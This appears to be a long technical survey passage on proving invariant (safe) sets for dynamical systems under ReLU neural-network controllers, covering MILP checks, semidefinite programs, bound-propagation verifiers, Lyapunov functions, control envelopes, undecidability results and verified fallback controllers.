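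A failed check doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The state (4, 0.5) leaves the box, but its trajectory never reaches a bad state. The solver returns the state that left, so the engineer can see which face to move or tilt.

Karg and Lucia tried the method on a plant with two states, which they call a double integrator, although their matrices describe an undamped oscillator. The network had ten ReLU units and was trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves a new optimisation problem at every time step. The candidate set, a ten-sided polygon, also came from the design of that controller. Karg and Lucia adjusted the network's last layer and added layers that clip its output to the permitted range. They then used the MILPs to show that every state in the polygon is still in it after one step. With a six-step version of the same problem, they showed that every trajectory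 from the polygon then enters a small region from which it converges to the target. They call the polygon "control-invariant", but their condition is invariance under this one network, which is stronger than the controlled invariance defined earlier.

### Polytopes with holes in continuous time

In continuous time, Nagumo's theorem limits the check to the boundary. Jouret and colleagues apply it to linear plants ẋ = Ax + Bu whose safe set is a polytope with holes cut out for obstacles. They cut each face along the borders of the network's regions. On each piece of a face the velocity is affine, so its outward component is largest at a corner of the piece. The outer polytope is invariant if and only if

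Cᵢ · (Aⱼv + bⱼ) ≤ 0

at every such corner v. Here Cᵢ is the outward direction of face i, and Aⱼv + bⱼ is the closed loop's velocity in region j. On an obstacle's face, the outward direction of the obstacle points into the safe set, so the sign reverses to ≥ 0.

The test needs the corners that the network's regions add. Suppose the upward velocity along the top edge of a square is 1 − |x|, with x running from −4 to 4. The velocity is −3 at both ends of the edge, which points into the square, but +1 in the middle, which points out. A ReLU network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a kink at x = 0. The border between two regions crosses the edge there, so the test includes that point.

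Jouret and colleagues' program divides the state space layer by layer, and it can drop a region that touches no boundary before later layers divide it further. They ran it on a point robot and a chain of wagons. The robot moves in a square with two obstacles, and a network trained by reinforcement learning sets its velocity directly. The chain has one to four wagons joined by springs and dampers, and its state consists of each wagon's position and velocity.

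They report region counts and running times, but not whether the controllers passed. The wagons could not have passed under any controller, because the set tested includes states in which a wagon is at the end of its permitted range and still moving outward, and no force can stop it instantly. As in Kim's example of a vehicle near a wall, the candidate set would also have to limit speed near the edge.

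Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, let a linear program search for the set. Each region gets its own affine function p · x + q, neighbouring functions must agree at shared corners, and the invariant set consists of the states where the resulting function is at least zero. At every corner v of every region, the program requires

p · (Av + a) + α(p · v + q) ≥ 0,

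where Av + a is the velocity and α is a fixed positive number. The function may fall along a trajectory, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the trajectory never crosses the edge. Because the unknowns p and q enter linearly, one linear program finds them all. If it finds no valid function, the algorithm divides some regions further and tries again, for up to an hour. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) adds a way to enlarge the result: solve for several values of α and take the union of the sets. A union of invariant sets is invariant, so the result is at least as large as the best single set.

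### Quadratic constraints and ellipsoids

Another family of methods ignores the regions. It replaces each unit by an inequality that its input z and output η always satisfy, and it searches for an invariant ellipsoid. The output of a ReLU unit always lies between zero and its input, so

η(z − η) ≥ 0.

Control engineers call this a sector constraint, because the unit's graph lies in the wedge between two lines through the origin, here with slopes 0 and 1. Let V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, so that the states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid. The method looks for a P and for weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

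V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0 for all x and all η.

For the real network the sum is never negative, so V can't grow, and every ellipsoid V(x) ≤ c is invariant. If the network has no constant terms, the left-hand side is a quadratic form in x and η. The condition then holds exactly when a certain matrix, whose entries depend linearly on P and the weights, has no positive eigenvalue. This is a linear matrix inequality, which can be solved efficiently by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The solver finds the ellipsoid, so nobody has to propose one.

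The inequality also admits behaviour that no ReLU unit shows, including η = 0 for every input, which amounts to switching the network off. A plant that is unstable without control therefore gets no certificate unless the controller has a linear part that bypasses the units. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use narrower wedges that hold only for a limited range of inputs, and add a second matrix inequality that keeps the ellipsoid inside that range. They measure all values from an equilibrium, which removes the constant terms. Their method also covers plants with time delays or unmodelled dynamics, and smooth units such as tanh, which the MILP encoding doesn't cover.

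The one-variable saturated controller shows how much can still be lost. Its largest invariant interval reaches from −5 to 5. Consider states with |x| ≤ r, where r is above 1. Measured from its value at x = 0, the output of the unit ReLU(x + 1) changes by between 1/r and 1 times x. The output of ReLU(x − 1) changes by between 0 and 1 − 1/r times x. The controller subtracts the second change from the first. Because the method gives each unit its own inequality, it has to allow for the weakest combination, a net gain of 2/r − 1. It can then succeed only if

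1.2 − (2/r − 1) ≤ 1, that is, r ≤ 5/3.

That is a third of the true interval. The real units never produce this combination, because one extreme occurs only at x = −r and the other only at x = r. A single wedge for the whole function sat, with slopes from 1/r to 1, gives the condition 1.2 − 1/r ≤ 1, so r ≤ 5, which is the exact limit.

In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) extend the approach to implicit networks, whose hidden values η solve η = φ(Wη + Uy). Here y is the measurement and φ applies the units' function to each entry. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. They warn that wedges valid for all inputs can still be conservative for ReLU units on an unstable plant. Their certified example has an unstable plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, but it uses leaky units, which output half their input when it is negative. The wedge then runs from slope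 0.5 to slope 1, which excludes zero. The certificate implies that the state shrinks to at most 0.49 of its size at each step, while the actual factor is 0.017. Their bound on the controller's total cost is 21% above the exact cost.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, keeps the exact description of a ReLU unit, which is η ≥ 0, η ≥ z and η(η − z) = 0. The function V may then also depend on the outputs of the units. The search is still a semidefinite program, and it can handle far more state variables than the region-by-region check:

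| Method | States | Hidden units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouret and colleagues, region by region | 2 | 32 | 28 s |
| | 2 | 512 | 4,541 s |
| | 8 | 16 | 1,629 s |
| Korda, semidefinite program | 10 | 100 | 1.2 s |
| | 10 | 500 | 59 s |
| | 30 | 200 | 59 s |

The comparison is rough because Jouret and colleagues decide exactly whether a given set is invariant, while Korda's program may fail even if the closed loop is stable. Korda's times also leave out preparing the problem, which took more than two hours in the largest cases. The program certified every stable system in Korda's random tests, but the networks in those tests had no constant terms. Doubling the state therefore doubled the action, so none of the networks could behave like an actuator that reaches its limit.

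Ellipsoids also fit badly around box-shaped sets of starting states. An ellipsoid centred at zero that contains a cube of half-width 1 in n dimensions must reach at least √n along some axis. With 30 state variables, that is more than 5, so the ellipsoid may include bad states.

Sometimes, though, an invariant ellipsoid exists where no invariant polytope does. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a plane that rotates at every step by an irrational fraction of a full turn. A disc around the centre of rotation is invariant, but the only invariant finite union of closed polyhedra that contains a starting point away from the centre is the whole plane.

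### Guards and resets

A plant that switches between equations adds cases to the check. A guard is the condition under which a particular equation applies, and a reset is a sudden change of state, such as the reversal of a ball's velocity when it hits the floor. Fijalkow and colleagues state the invariance condition separately for each transition t, with guard gₜ and update fₜ:

fₜ(I ∩ gₜ) ⊆ I

In the face-by-face check, each face then needs one MILP per transition, with the guard among the constraints. For a bouncing ball, that is one for flight and one for impact. Suppose the candidate allows the ball to hit the floor at up to 10 metres per second, and each bounce keeps 90% of the speed. The impact check excludes mid-air states and only has to confirm that the candidate also contains upward speeds of up to 9 metres per second at the floor.

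One can also combine all the cases into a single problem. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) describes both the plant's pieces and the network with mixed-integer linear constraints, where extra integer variables select the piece. This avoids separate runs but gives the solver more branches to search.

### What no algorithm can decide

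A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no. The face-by-face check decides whether a given polytope is invariant under a piecewise-affine closed loop, but several broader questions are undecidable.

*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) cites the known result that no algorithm can always decide whether a piecewise-affine system with two or more variables ever reaches a given state, because such systems can imitate any computer program. For systems with one variable and only two pieces, the question was still open when *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) appeared.

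Korda proves that no algorithm can decide whether a linear plant under a ReLU network is globally asymptotically stable, that is, whether every trajectory converges to zero and those starting close to zero stay close. Earlier work had shown that stability is undecidable for systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), and a network can reproduce any of these systems because two ReLU units compute the saturation function sat exactly. Therefore, no algorithm can compute from the weights how large a semidefinite program must be to certify every stable loop. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the result to model predictive controllers, even those that look only one step ahead.

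The question closest to the search for a certificate is whether a system with linear updates and linear guards has an invariant polyhedron, with any number of faces, that excludes the bad states. Monniaux (2026) shows in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* that no algorithm can decide this, even for deterministic systems with six variables.

The proof builds a system around an arbitrary program for a simple counting machine. As the machine runs, a clock t and a second variable y follow the parabola y = t(t + 1)/2. After each step of the machine, the system copies both variables, runs the copies back along the parabola to t = 0, and enters a bad state if the copy of y is then negative. In actual runs that copy always ends at zero, so the system is safe. If the machine halts, it has visited finitely many states, and Monniaux constructs a bounded invariant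 polyhedron around them. If it runs forever, any polyhedron that contains all the visited states must extend to infinity in a straight line. The parabola eventually rises above every straight line, so the polyhedron also contains points below the parabola, and running back from those leads to a bad state. So although the system is always safe, an invariant polyhedron exists exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

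Monniaux's construction needs guards and jumps, so it applies to piecewise-linear plants with resets but doesn't settle the case of a linear plant under a continuous ReLU network. The problem is also still open for two to five variables. When an invariant polyhedron exists, a program can find it by checking candidates in turn, though this may take impractically long. If the face directions are fixed in advance, as in a template, it is decidable whether an invariant polyhedron exists, but Monniaux notes that the general decision procedures do not scale.

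## How are invariants certified when the plant is nonlinear?

The face-by-face check for linear plants is exact because a linear function takes its largest value on a polytope at a corner. A pendulum's equations contain the sine of its angle, so its largest next state may come from anywhere inside the candidate set, and an MILP cannot express the sine. Verifiers therefore replace each nonlinear function with simpler ones that bound it from above and below, which loses precision. They can recover precision by dividing the state space into smaller pieces, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. The candidate's shape also becomes a problem, because a simple box is rarely invariant under a nonlinear closed loop.

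### Tables of intervals

For the cart-pole, Bacci and colleagues put tables of intervals into their MILPs. The program cuts the range of the variables that enter the nonlinear terms into cells, and bounds each term on each cell. In the cart-pole's equations these variables are the pole's angle and angular velocity, since the chosen action fixes the push on the cart. For a term s = h(x) that lies between aᵢ and bᵢ on the cell [ℓᵢ, uᵢ], the table becomes

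Σ zᵢ = 1, with every zᵢ either 0 or 1

Σ ℓᵢzᵢ ≤ x ≤ Σ uᵢzᵢ

Σ aᵢzᵢ ≤ s ≤ Σ bᵢzᵢ

Exactly one zᵢ equals 1, and it marks the cell that contains x. The solver may combine any x in that cell with any s between the cell's two bounds. These combinations always include the true pair, so a proof remains valid, but they also include many pairs that never occur.

A small plant shows the effect. Let

x⁺ = x + sin x + u, with u = −1.5 sat(x),

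where sat is the two-unit network from the earlier examples. Between −1 and 1 the next state is sin x − 0.5x, which never exceeds 0.35 in size, so [−1, 1] is invariant. With a single cell, however, the solver can combine x = −1 with s = 0.84, which is the sine of 1. It then reports a next state of 1.34, outside the interval. Two cells are enough for a proof.

| Cells on [−1, 1] | Largest next state the solver finds |
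|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.47 |
| Exact value | 0.34 |

Each doubling of the number of cells halves the excess over the exact value. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) also solves one problem per cell, but it bounds the plant's equations by two affine functions instead of two constants. For example, sin x is at most x on the cell from 0 to 1, so the next state is at most 0.5x, and therefore at most 0.5, compared with 0.84 in the two-cell table.

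Sloped bounds reduce the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear variables. With 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion.

### Linear bounds and splitting

The MILP encoding treats the network exactly, and this limits the size of network it can handle. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead encloses the network and the plant together between linear functions. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains, it treats the closed loop as a chain of elementary operations, such as sums, products, sines and ReLU units, and bounds each one separately. For a ReLU unit whose input v ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the bounds are

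αv ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

where α can be any slope between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the verifier substitutes these bounds backwards, one operation at a time, until only the state variables remain. The result is a linear function that bounds the next state over a whole box, and its maximum is at a corner. A box is invariant if the verifier can show in this way, for every face, that no next state lies beyond it.

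Backward substitution keeps track of variables that occur more than once. In the example on [−1, 1], plain interval arithmetic maximises x, sin x and −1.5x separately and adds the results, which gives an upper bound of 3.34. Linear bounds first combine x and −1.5x into −0.5x, and a suitable line above the sine then gives an upper bound of 0.42, so a single pass proves the interval invariant.

A single pass may fail on a larger box. On [−2, 2], each of the network's two units can be on or off. If the verifier uses the lower slope α = 0, its upper bound on the next state is about 6, which exceeds the limit of 2. Splitting the interval at zero fixes one unit as on or off in each half, and the upper bounds fall to about 1.9 on the right and 1.5 on the left. The lower bounds also stay within the interval, so [−2, 2] is invariant.

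This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting the sub-boxes that it cannot yet certify, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. One rule is to split along the variable with the largest product of box width and linear-bound coefficient. Before the splitting starts, a gradient search looks for a state that leaves the candidate set, since one such state proves that the set is not invariant. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in time, it returns "unknown".

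Ye and colleagues use splitting to search for a set as well as to check one. Their program starts with the whole permitted region as a single box. It keeps a box if some input provably moves all of it into the current union of boxes. Otherwise it halves the box, or discards it if it is already below a minimum width. It repeats this until the union no longer changes. They look for controlled invariant sets, but the same loop would find an invariant set for a given controller if the network's action replaced the search over inputs. They also prove that if some input moves a state strictly inside the union, every small enough box around that state passes the test. If no input does, boxes around the state may fail however small they are.

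### Slanted boxes and moving corners

Splitting cannot certify a candidate set that has the wrong shape. If the state includes a position and its velocity, an upright box fails because some states at its edge are still moving outward, as with the set tested for the chain of wagons. The set needs slanted or curved sides to limit the speed near the edge.

Harapanahalli and colleagues look for a slanted box by choosing new coordinates y = Tx, where T is an invertible matrix. An upright box in y is a slanted box in x. To choose T, they linearise the closed loop around its resting point and take the directions in which the linear system decays independently. Along each of these directions, the linear system's state moves inward at both faces of the box.

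They also get a whole family of invariant sets from one successful box. Let a be the corner with the smallest coordinates and b the corner with the largest. Both corners move according to an embedding system, which has twice as many variables as the plant:

ȧᵢ = a lower bound on the i-th velocity over the face where xᵢ = aᵢ

ḃᵢ = an upper bound on the i-th velocity over the face where xᵢ = bᵢ

The bounds cover all permitted disturbances. If no coordinate of a is decreasing and no coordinate of b is increasing at the start, the velocity on every face points into the box or along that face, so the box is invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

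Their main theorem adds that every later box [a(t), b(t)] is invariant too, that each lies inside the earlier ones, and that the boxes converge to a limiting box that attracts every trajectory that starts in the first. The theorem requires bounds that never get looser when the box gets smaller. With such bounds, a box that starts inside another stays inside it as both evolve. The box a moment after the start lies inside the starting box, so each later box also lies inside the one from a moment before. The corners therefore never move outward, and every box passes the invariance test.

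The continuous version of the saturated example, with a disturbance of up to 0.1, makes this concrete:

ẋ = 0.2x − sat(x) + w

For the interval [−4, 4], the upper endpoint moves at 0.8 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.1 and the lower endpoint at +0.1. The interval therefore shrinks towards [−0.125, 0.125], and every interval along the way is invariant. Running the embedding system backwards enlarges the interval towards [−4.5, 4.5], so a single trajectory of the two endpoints gives the whole family of invariant intervals.

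Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on two vehicles with eight state variables in total. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the other vehicle follow it. The first slanted box took 0.38 seconds to verify, and the family of 93 nested sets took about 40 seconds. These sets lie near the resting point. In the first one, the leader's position and velocity differ from their resting values by at most 0.06 in each direction, while the edge of the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 units away. The certificate therefore covers the vehicles once they have almost come to rest, but not while they are driving past the obstacles.

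### Sublevel sets of Lyapunov functions

Curved invariant sets can come from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. The states with V below some level c form an invariant set if this decrease holds throughout the set. However, a verifier can confirm the decrease only on a bounded region X, and in discrete time a state may jump out of X to where the decrease has not been checked.

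Ledesma Martin and Pauli close this gap with a proposition that follows earlier work. Let X_outer be a larger region that contains every state the closed loop can reach from X in one step. The shell between the two regions, X_outer without X, is where a state lands if it leaves X. Let c* be the smallest value of V on the shell and choose any c between 0 and c*. Then the set

I = {x in X : V(x) < c}

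is invariant. To see this, take any x in I other than the resting point. Its next state x⁺ satisfies V(x⁺) < V(x) < c < c*. If x⁺ were outside X, it would be in the shell, where V is at least c*, which is a contradiction. So x⁺ is in X, and since V(x⁺) < c, it is in I. The resting point stays where it is. (The proposition in the paper defines the set over the whole state space, where V could be low again beyond the shell. The paper's algorithm restricts the set to X, as here.)

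The set certified at level c* can be much smaller than the verified region. Suppose X is the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, and V = x₁² + 4x₂². The smallest value of V on the shell is 1, at (1, 0), so the certified set is at most an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.5, which covers 39% of the square. With V = x₁² + x₂², the set could be a disc that covers 79%.

The experiments show the same effect. One type of network in the study keeps V between two quadratic functions, and the designer sets how far apart they can be. In single runs on a pendulum, raising the permitted ratio of steepest to flattest slope from 2 to 32 reduced the certified area from 1,511 to 232.

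More flexible functions did not always give larger sets. Before the program extended the search beyond the training region, the sets found with this type of network had an average area of 132 on the pendulum, against 60 with an ordinary quadratic V, and 13.6 against 12.1 on a path-tracking task. When the program then verified further rings around the region, the quadratic function did better on path tracking, with 56 against 24 for the network. Both plants have only two state variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained each controller to suit its Lyapunov function, so the results do not indicate how often the method would succeed for a controller that had already been trained.

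Near the resting point, V changes so little that numerical solvers cannot confirm that it falls, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of that point out of the check. This leaves a gap in the proof above, because a state in the neighbourhood might in principle jump out of I. A separate check that every state in the neighbourhood stays in I after one step would close the gap.

The α,β-CROWN tutorial avoids another source of waste. Verifying that V falls throughout a box B₀ demands too much, because states with V above the chosen level do not belong to the set anyway. It is enough to verify, for every x in B₀, that

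either V(x) ≥ c, or V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B₀,

with κ a fixed number between 0 and 1. The states in B₀ with V < c then form an invariant set from which every trajectory converges. The method therefore misses some safe controllers. One that keeps a machine safely circling has invariant sets, but no function V that falls towards a single resting point throughout them.

### An envelope of permitted actions

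Engineers often know from the physics what an invariant set looks like. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) build on this knowledge in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that interact with differential equations. It can express the claim that a condition holds after any number of rounds of control and motion.

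In this method, a person first describes a control envelope, which is the set of actions a controller may take in each state. They then use a proof assistant to prove that every controller within the envelope keeps the plant in some invariant set. Finally, a network verifier checks that the network's action is within the envelope in every state of that set. If it is, the safety proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time. This check evaluates the network only once per state and needs no plant equations, so no error builds up over time.

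The stopping-distance example from the first section can serve as an envelope. There, a vehicle moving at 4 metres per second needed a gap of 8 metres to stop in time. Suppose the controller decides every tenth of a second. Coasting until the next decision uses 0.4 metres, so the envelope permits it only if the gap is more than 8.4 metres. Accelerating at 1 metre per second squared uses slightly more distance and lengthens the stopping distance, so it needs a gap of about 8.81 metres. The envelope always permits braking. A network can optimise comfort or fuel economy within these limits.

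The limits are quadratic in the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the limits with linear pieces and use an existing verifier to search for violations. Because a ReLU network is affine near any violation, they can decide exactly, region by region, whether the violation is real or caused by the approximation. For polynomial conditions and piecewise-linear networks, this procedure always terminates with the correct answer.

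The main test concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. There are eight networks, one for each previous advisory, and each has six hidden layers of 45 units. Earlier research had proved an envelope and an invariant set for this problem. Two of the eight networks, those used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed with the other aircraft in level flight. Each proof took less than half an hour. The proofs exclude cases in which the network reports no conflict.

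The other six networks failed, and the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations for each. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advisory was to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend too, a less complete search found violations even for the two networks that had passed.

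Training can also miss rare failures. A controller trained to steer an airship in random wind performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input range because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

This method requires people to prove an envelope before they can check the network against it. If the envelope is narrow, the check can also reject a safe network, since an action outside the envelope is not necessarily dangerous.

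### Bending the state space

A regulator who receives a finished controller may have neither an envelope nor a Lyapunov function. Song and colleagues address this case in a paper from October 2026. To prove invariance with α,β-CROWN, which accepts only boxes as input, they fix a box in advance and train a second network to transform the state space so that the box can serve as the invariant set.

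The second network is invertible: it computes a function T that assigns to every state x exactly one point y = T(x) in a new space of the same dimension, and it can also compute the way back, T⁻¹. In the new coordinates, one step of the closed loop F is

G(y) = T(F(T⁻¹(y))).

The candidate is the cube C in which every coordinate of y lies between −1 and 1. Training adjusts T and keeps the controller and the cube fixed. In each round, the program samples points from the interior and surface of the cube, adds points that leave the cube, which it finds by gradient search, and reuses difficult surface points from earlier rounds. It follows each point for three steps and applies a penalty if the point leaves a slightly smaller cube, with half-width 0.995. Another penalty keeps the centre of the resulting set close to a state that domain experts prefer.

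Checking three steps from sampled points does not prove that C is invariant under G, so α,β-CROWN must then verify that G(y) is in C for every y in C. If this succeeds, the set I = T⁻¹(C) is invariant in the original space. For any x in I, the point T(x) is in C, so G(T(x)) is also in C. But G(T(x)) equals T(F(x)), so F(x) is in I. This argument holds for any invertible T, so poor training can only make the verification fail.

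Song and colleagues trained 45 controllers by reinforcement learning and then left them unchanged. Twenty were for a pendulum with two state variables, 20 for a cart-pole with four, and five for an aerial vehicle with six. Their method found a proved invariant set for all 45 controllers, while the baseline found none. The baseline was adapted from a leading method that normally adjusts the controller and a Lyapunov function together, but Song and colleagues had to keep the controller fixed. Its failure shows that the older method depends on adjusting the controller, so it is a weak baseline for finished controllers. The new method was also faster for all the pendulum and cart-pole controllers. It was slower for the five vehicle controllers, partly because the baseline stopped quickly on those without finding a set.

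The proofs concern a model that advances in discrete time steps, so a real vehicle could leave the set briefly between two steps. To account for this, Song and colleagues propose enlarging the set by a bound on the motion between steps and checking that the larger set contains no bad state.

### Size and dimension

The existence of an invariant set is weak evidence about a controller. If a continuous closed loop has an equilibrium that all nearby trajectories stay close to and converge to, it has arbitrarily small invariant sets around that point, and these may exclude most of the starting states. In their tests, Song and colleagues compared the volume of each set with that of a box whose dimensions domain experts had chosen, and did not specify starting or unsafe states.

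| Plant | State variables | Preferred volume | Median volume found | Share of preferred volume | Share of the smallest upright box around the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1.8 | 1.307 | 73% | about 51% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 39% | about 3% |
| Aerial vehicle | 6 | 51.2 | 0.012 | 0.02% | about 0.3% |

The last column follows from the median widths that Song and colleagues report for each variable. The cart-pole sets ranged from 4% to 150% of the preferred volume, depending on the controller. For the vehicle, all five sets were close to 0.02%. A vehicle that starts at a random point in the preferred box has at most about a one in 4,000 chance of being covered by the certificate.

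Part of this collapse comes simply from having more variables. A box with a quarter of the preferred width in every variable has 6% of the preferred volume in two dimensions and 0.02% in six. But the vehicle's sets extend slightly further than the experts asked in three of the six variables, and the axis-aligned boxes around them have about 8% of the preferred volume. Most of the loss comes from the sets' shape, since they fill only about 0.3% of those boxes. A ball would fill 79% of its box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 8% in six, so the sets are much thinner than dimension alone would make them. They probably permit a given position only together with a narrow range of velocities and angles.

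A thin set is hard to use for a safety requirement, because these requirements usually specify a range for each variable, and every combination of values within those ranges must be safe. The set can still be useful if the machine's starting state is known, because an operator can apply T to that state and check whether the result lies in the cube.

It is also unclear whether the sets are small because the controllers are unsafe elsewhere or because the method misses safe states. Finding out would require computing each controller's largest invariant set, which Song and colleagues leave to future work.

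The search also takes more computation when there are more state variables. For the vehicle, Song and colleagues sampled 16 times as many points per training round as for the other plants, although its controllers had only 24 units instead of 128. Computation grows in the same way for branch and bound, because halving a box once along every variable gives four pieces in two dimensions, 64 in six and 256 in eight. The number of variables matters more here than the size of the controller. The collision-avoidance networks had 270 units, but only three inputs varied in level flight.

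Even a small invariant set can be useful because, as Harapanahalli and colleagues point out, a finite-time safety guarantee extends to unlimited time if the system is certain to enter an invariant set. A verifier can compute reach sets from the starting states until one of them lies entirely inside the invariant set. If neither the reach sets nor the invariant set contains a bad state, the union of them all is a safe invariant set. But the whole over-approximated reach set has to fit inside the invariant set. To fit inside a set as thin as those of the aerial vehicle, an upright box would have to be far narrower than the set itself in at least some of the variables.

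## What can be done when no invariant is found?

A search for an invariant set can fail even when the controller is safe. Bacci and colleagues proved their cruise-control network safe only with the custom template, after rectangles and octagons had failed. An engineer who had tried only those two could not have told from the results whether the network was safe.

### What an inconclusive result means

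A search may fail because the controller is unsafe. It may also fail because the over-approximation is too coarse, because no set of the chosen shape is invariant, or because the program runs out of time. The output often looks the same in all four cases.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, give examples of the last two causes. They search for invariant sets of the form E(x) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial with a fixed maximum degree. For a pendulum under a simple controller, a search up to degree 2 found nothing in two hours, but a search up to degree 4 succeeded in 23 seconds. For a platoon of eight cars, a search up to degree 4 succeeded in nine minutes, but a search up to degree 8 ran out of time, even though the polynomial found by the smaller search was among its candidates.

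A concrete trajectory into a bad state proves that the closed loop is unsafe. In the saturated example, rounding to multiples of 3 gave sets that contained bad states, but no simulation from [3, 4] could reach one, because every trajectory from there is safe. If the starting states were [3, 5.01], even the exact sets would contain a bad state at step 35, and simulating from 5.01 would show that this failure is real.

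No method can always find either a proof or a violation. Piecewise-affine systems can simulate any computer program, and *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that so can a ReLU network in a loop with a plant that only turns the network's output into the next state. No algorithm can therefore decide for every ReLU network whether the closed loop ever reaches a bad state. This holds even for a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

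For piecewise-linear plants, a program can eventually find a violation whenever the loop is unsafe. It computes the exact set of states reachable after each step, which is a finite union of polyhedra, and checks that set for bad states. If some sound method eventually found a proof for every safe loop, running it alongside this search would decide every case, which contradicts the theorem. So every sound method runs forever or gives up on some safe loops.

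### Learning the set from counterexamples

If the shape of the set is the obstacle, a second neural network can learn it. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) trains a network g that assigns a number to every state, and takes the states with g(x) ≥ 0 as the candidate set.

Lechner and colleagues use policies that are Bayesian neural networks, which draw new random weights at each step and compute the action with them. If the weights follow a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, there is usually a small chance of an extreme action at every step, and over an unlimited run such an action is likely to occur. They therefore restrict each weight to within ε of its mean, discarding draws outside that range, and look for the largest ε for which they can prove safety. With ε = 0, the policy is an ordinary network.

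A verifier checks each candidate against the three conditions for a safe invariant set. Every starting state must have g(x) ≥ 0, and every bad state must have g(x) < 0. From every x with g(x) ≥ 0, and for all permitted weights, the next state x′ must also have g(x′) ≥ 0.

An MILP that contains the plant, the policy and g can check this one-step condition. The random weights add little difficulty because the output z of a ReLU unit is never negative. If a weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, its product with z therefore lies between (m − ε)z and (m + ε)z, and both bounds are linear in z. The solver maximises g(x) − g(x′) to find the worst violation.

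If the verifier finds a violation, it adds the states to the training data and g is trained further. For a pair (x, x′) that violates the one-step condition, the penalty is the product of two factors. One shrinks as g(x) falls and the other shrinks as g(x′) rises, so training can reduce the penalty by either removing x from the set or adding x′ to it. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violations.

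Labelling random states by simulation also helps. A state is labelled "outside" if a simulated run from it reaches a bad state, and "inside" otherwise. Some "inside" labels will be wrong, because a run may reach a bad state after the simulation stops. Wrong labels can't lead to a false proof, though, because the verifier checks the final set.

The table gives the largest ε, in standard deviations of the weights, that Lechner and colleagues could certify. A dash means the search failed.

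| Plant | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining on counterexamples | Retraining and simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | From second layer | – | 1.5 | 2 |
| | All layers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | From second layer | – | 2 | 2 |
| | All layers | – | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Collision avoidance | From second layer | – | – | 2 |
| | All layers | – | – | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining, though collision avoidance also needed the simulated labels. With both, each search took 40 seconds to 15 minutes. The plants have only two or three state variables, and Lechner and colleagues replaced the pendulum's nonlinear equations with piecewise-linear ones so that an MILP solver could handle them.

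A certificate for a range of weights is also useful if training continues. Every network with weights in the range is safe, so an engineer can keep improving the policy and move any weight that leaves the range back to its edge.

The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it reaches its time limit, but this only means that it found no invariant. The counterexamples it finds during the search are single steps that leave a candidate set, and the states they start from may never occur in a real run. Lechner and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a range of weights is unsafe.

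### Guarding the network with a verified program

Zhu and colleagues prove that a simpler controller is safe and let it override the network, which they leave unverified. They first search for a linear rule whose actions resemble the network's on simulated runs. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such rule sets the control action to u = −12.05η − 5.87ω. They then look for a polynomial E that is positive on every bad state, at most zero on every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next under the rule. The set of states x where E(x) ≤ 0 is then a safe invariant set for the rule.

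At each step, the guard uses the plant's equations to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that predicted state is in the invariant set, the guard applies the action. Otherwise it applies the rule's action, which keeps the state in the set. The state therefore never leaves the set, whatever the network outputs.

One rule may not be enough for all starting states. If the proof fails, the program halves the region of starting states around a sampled state and tries again. Once it has a proof for a region, it picks a starting state that the invariant set does not contain and repeats the process from there.

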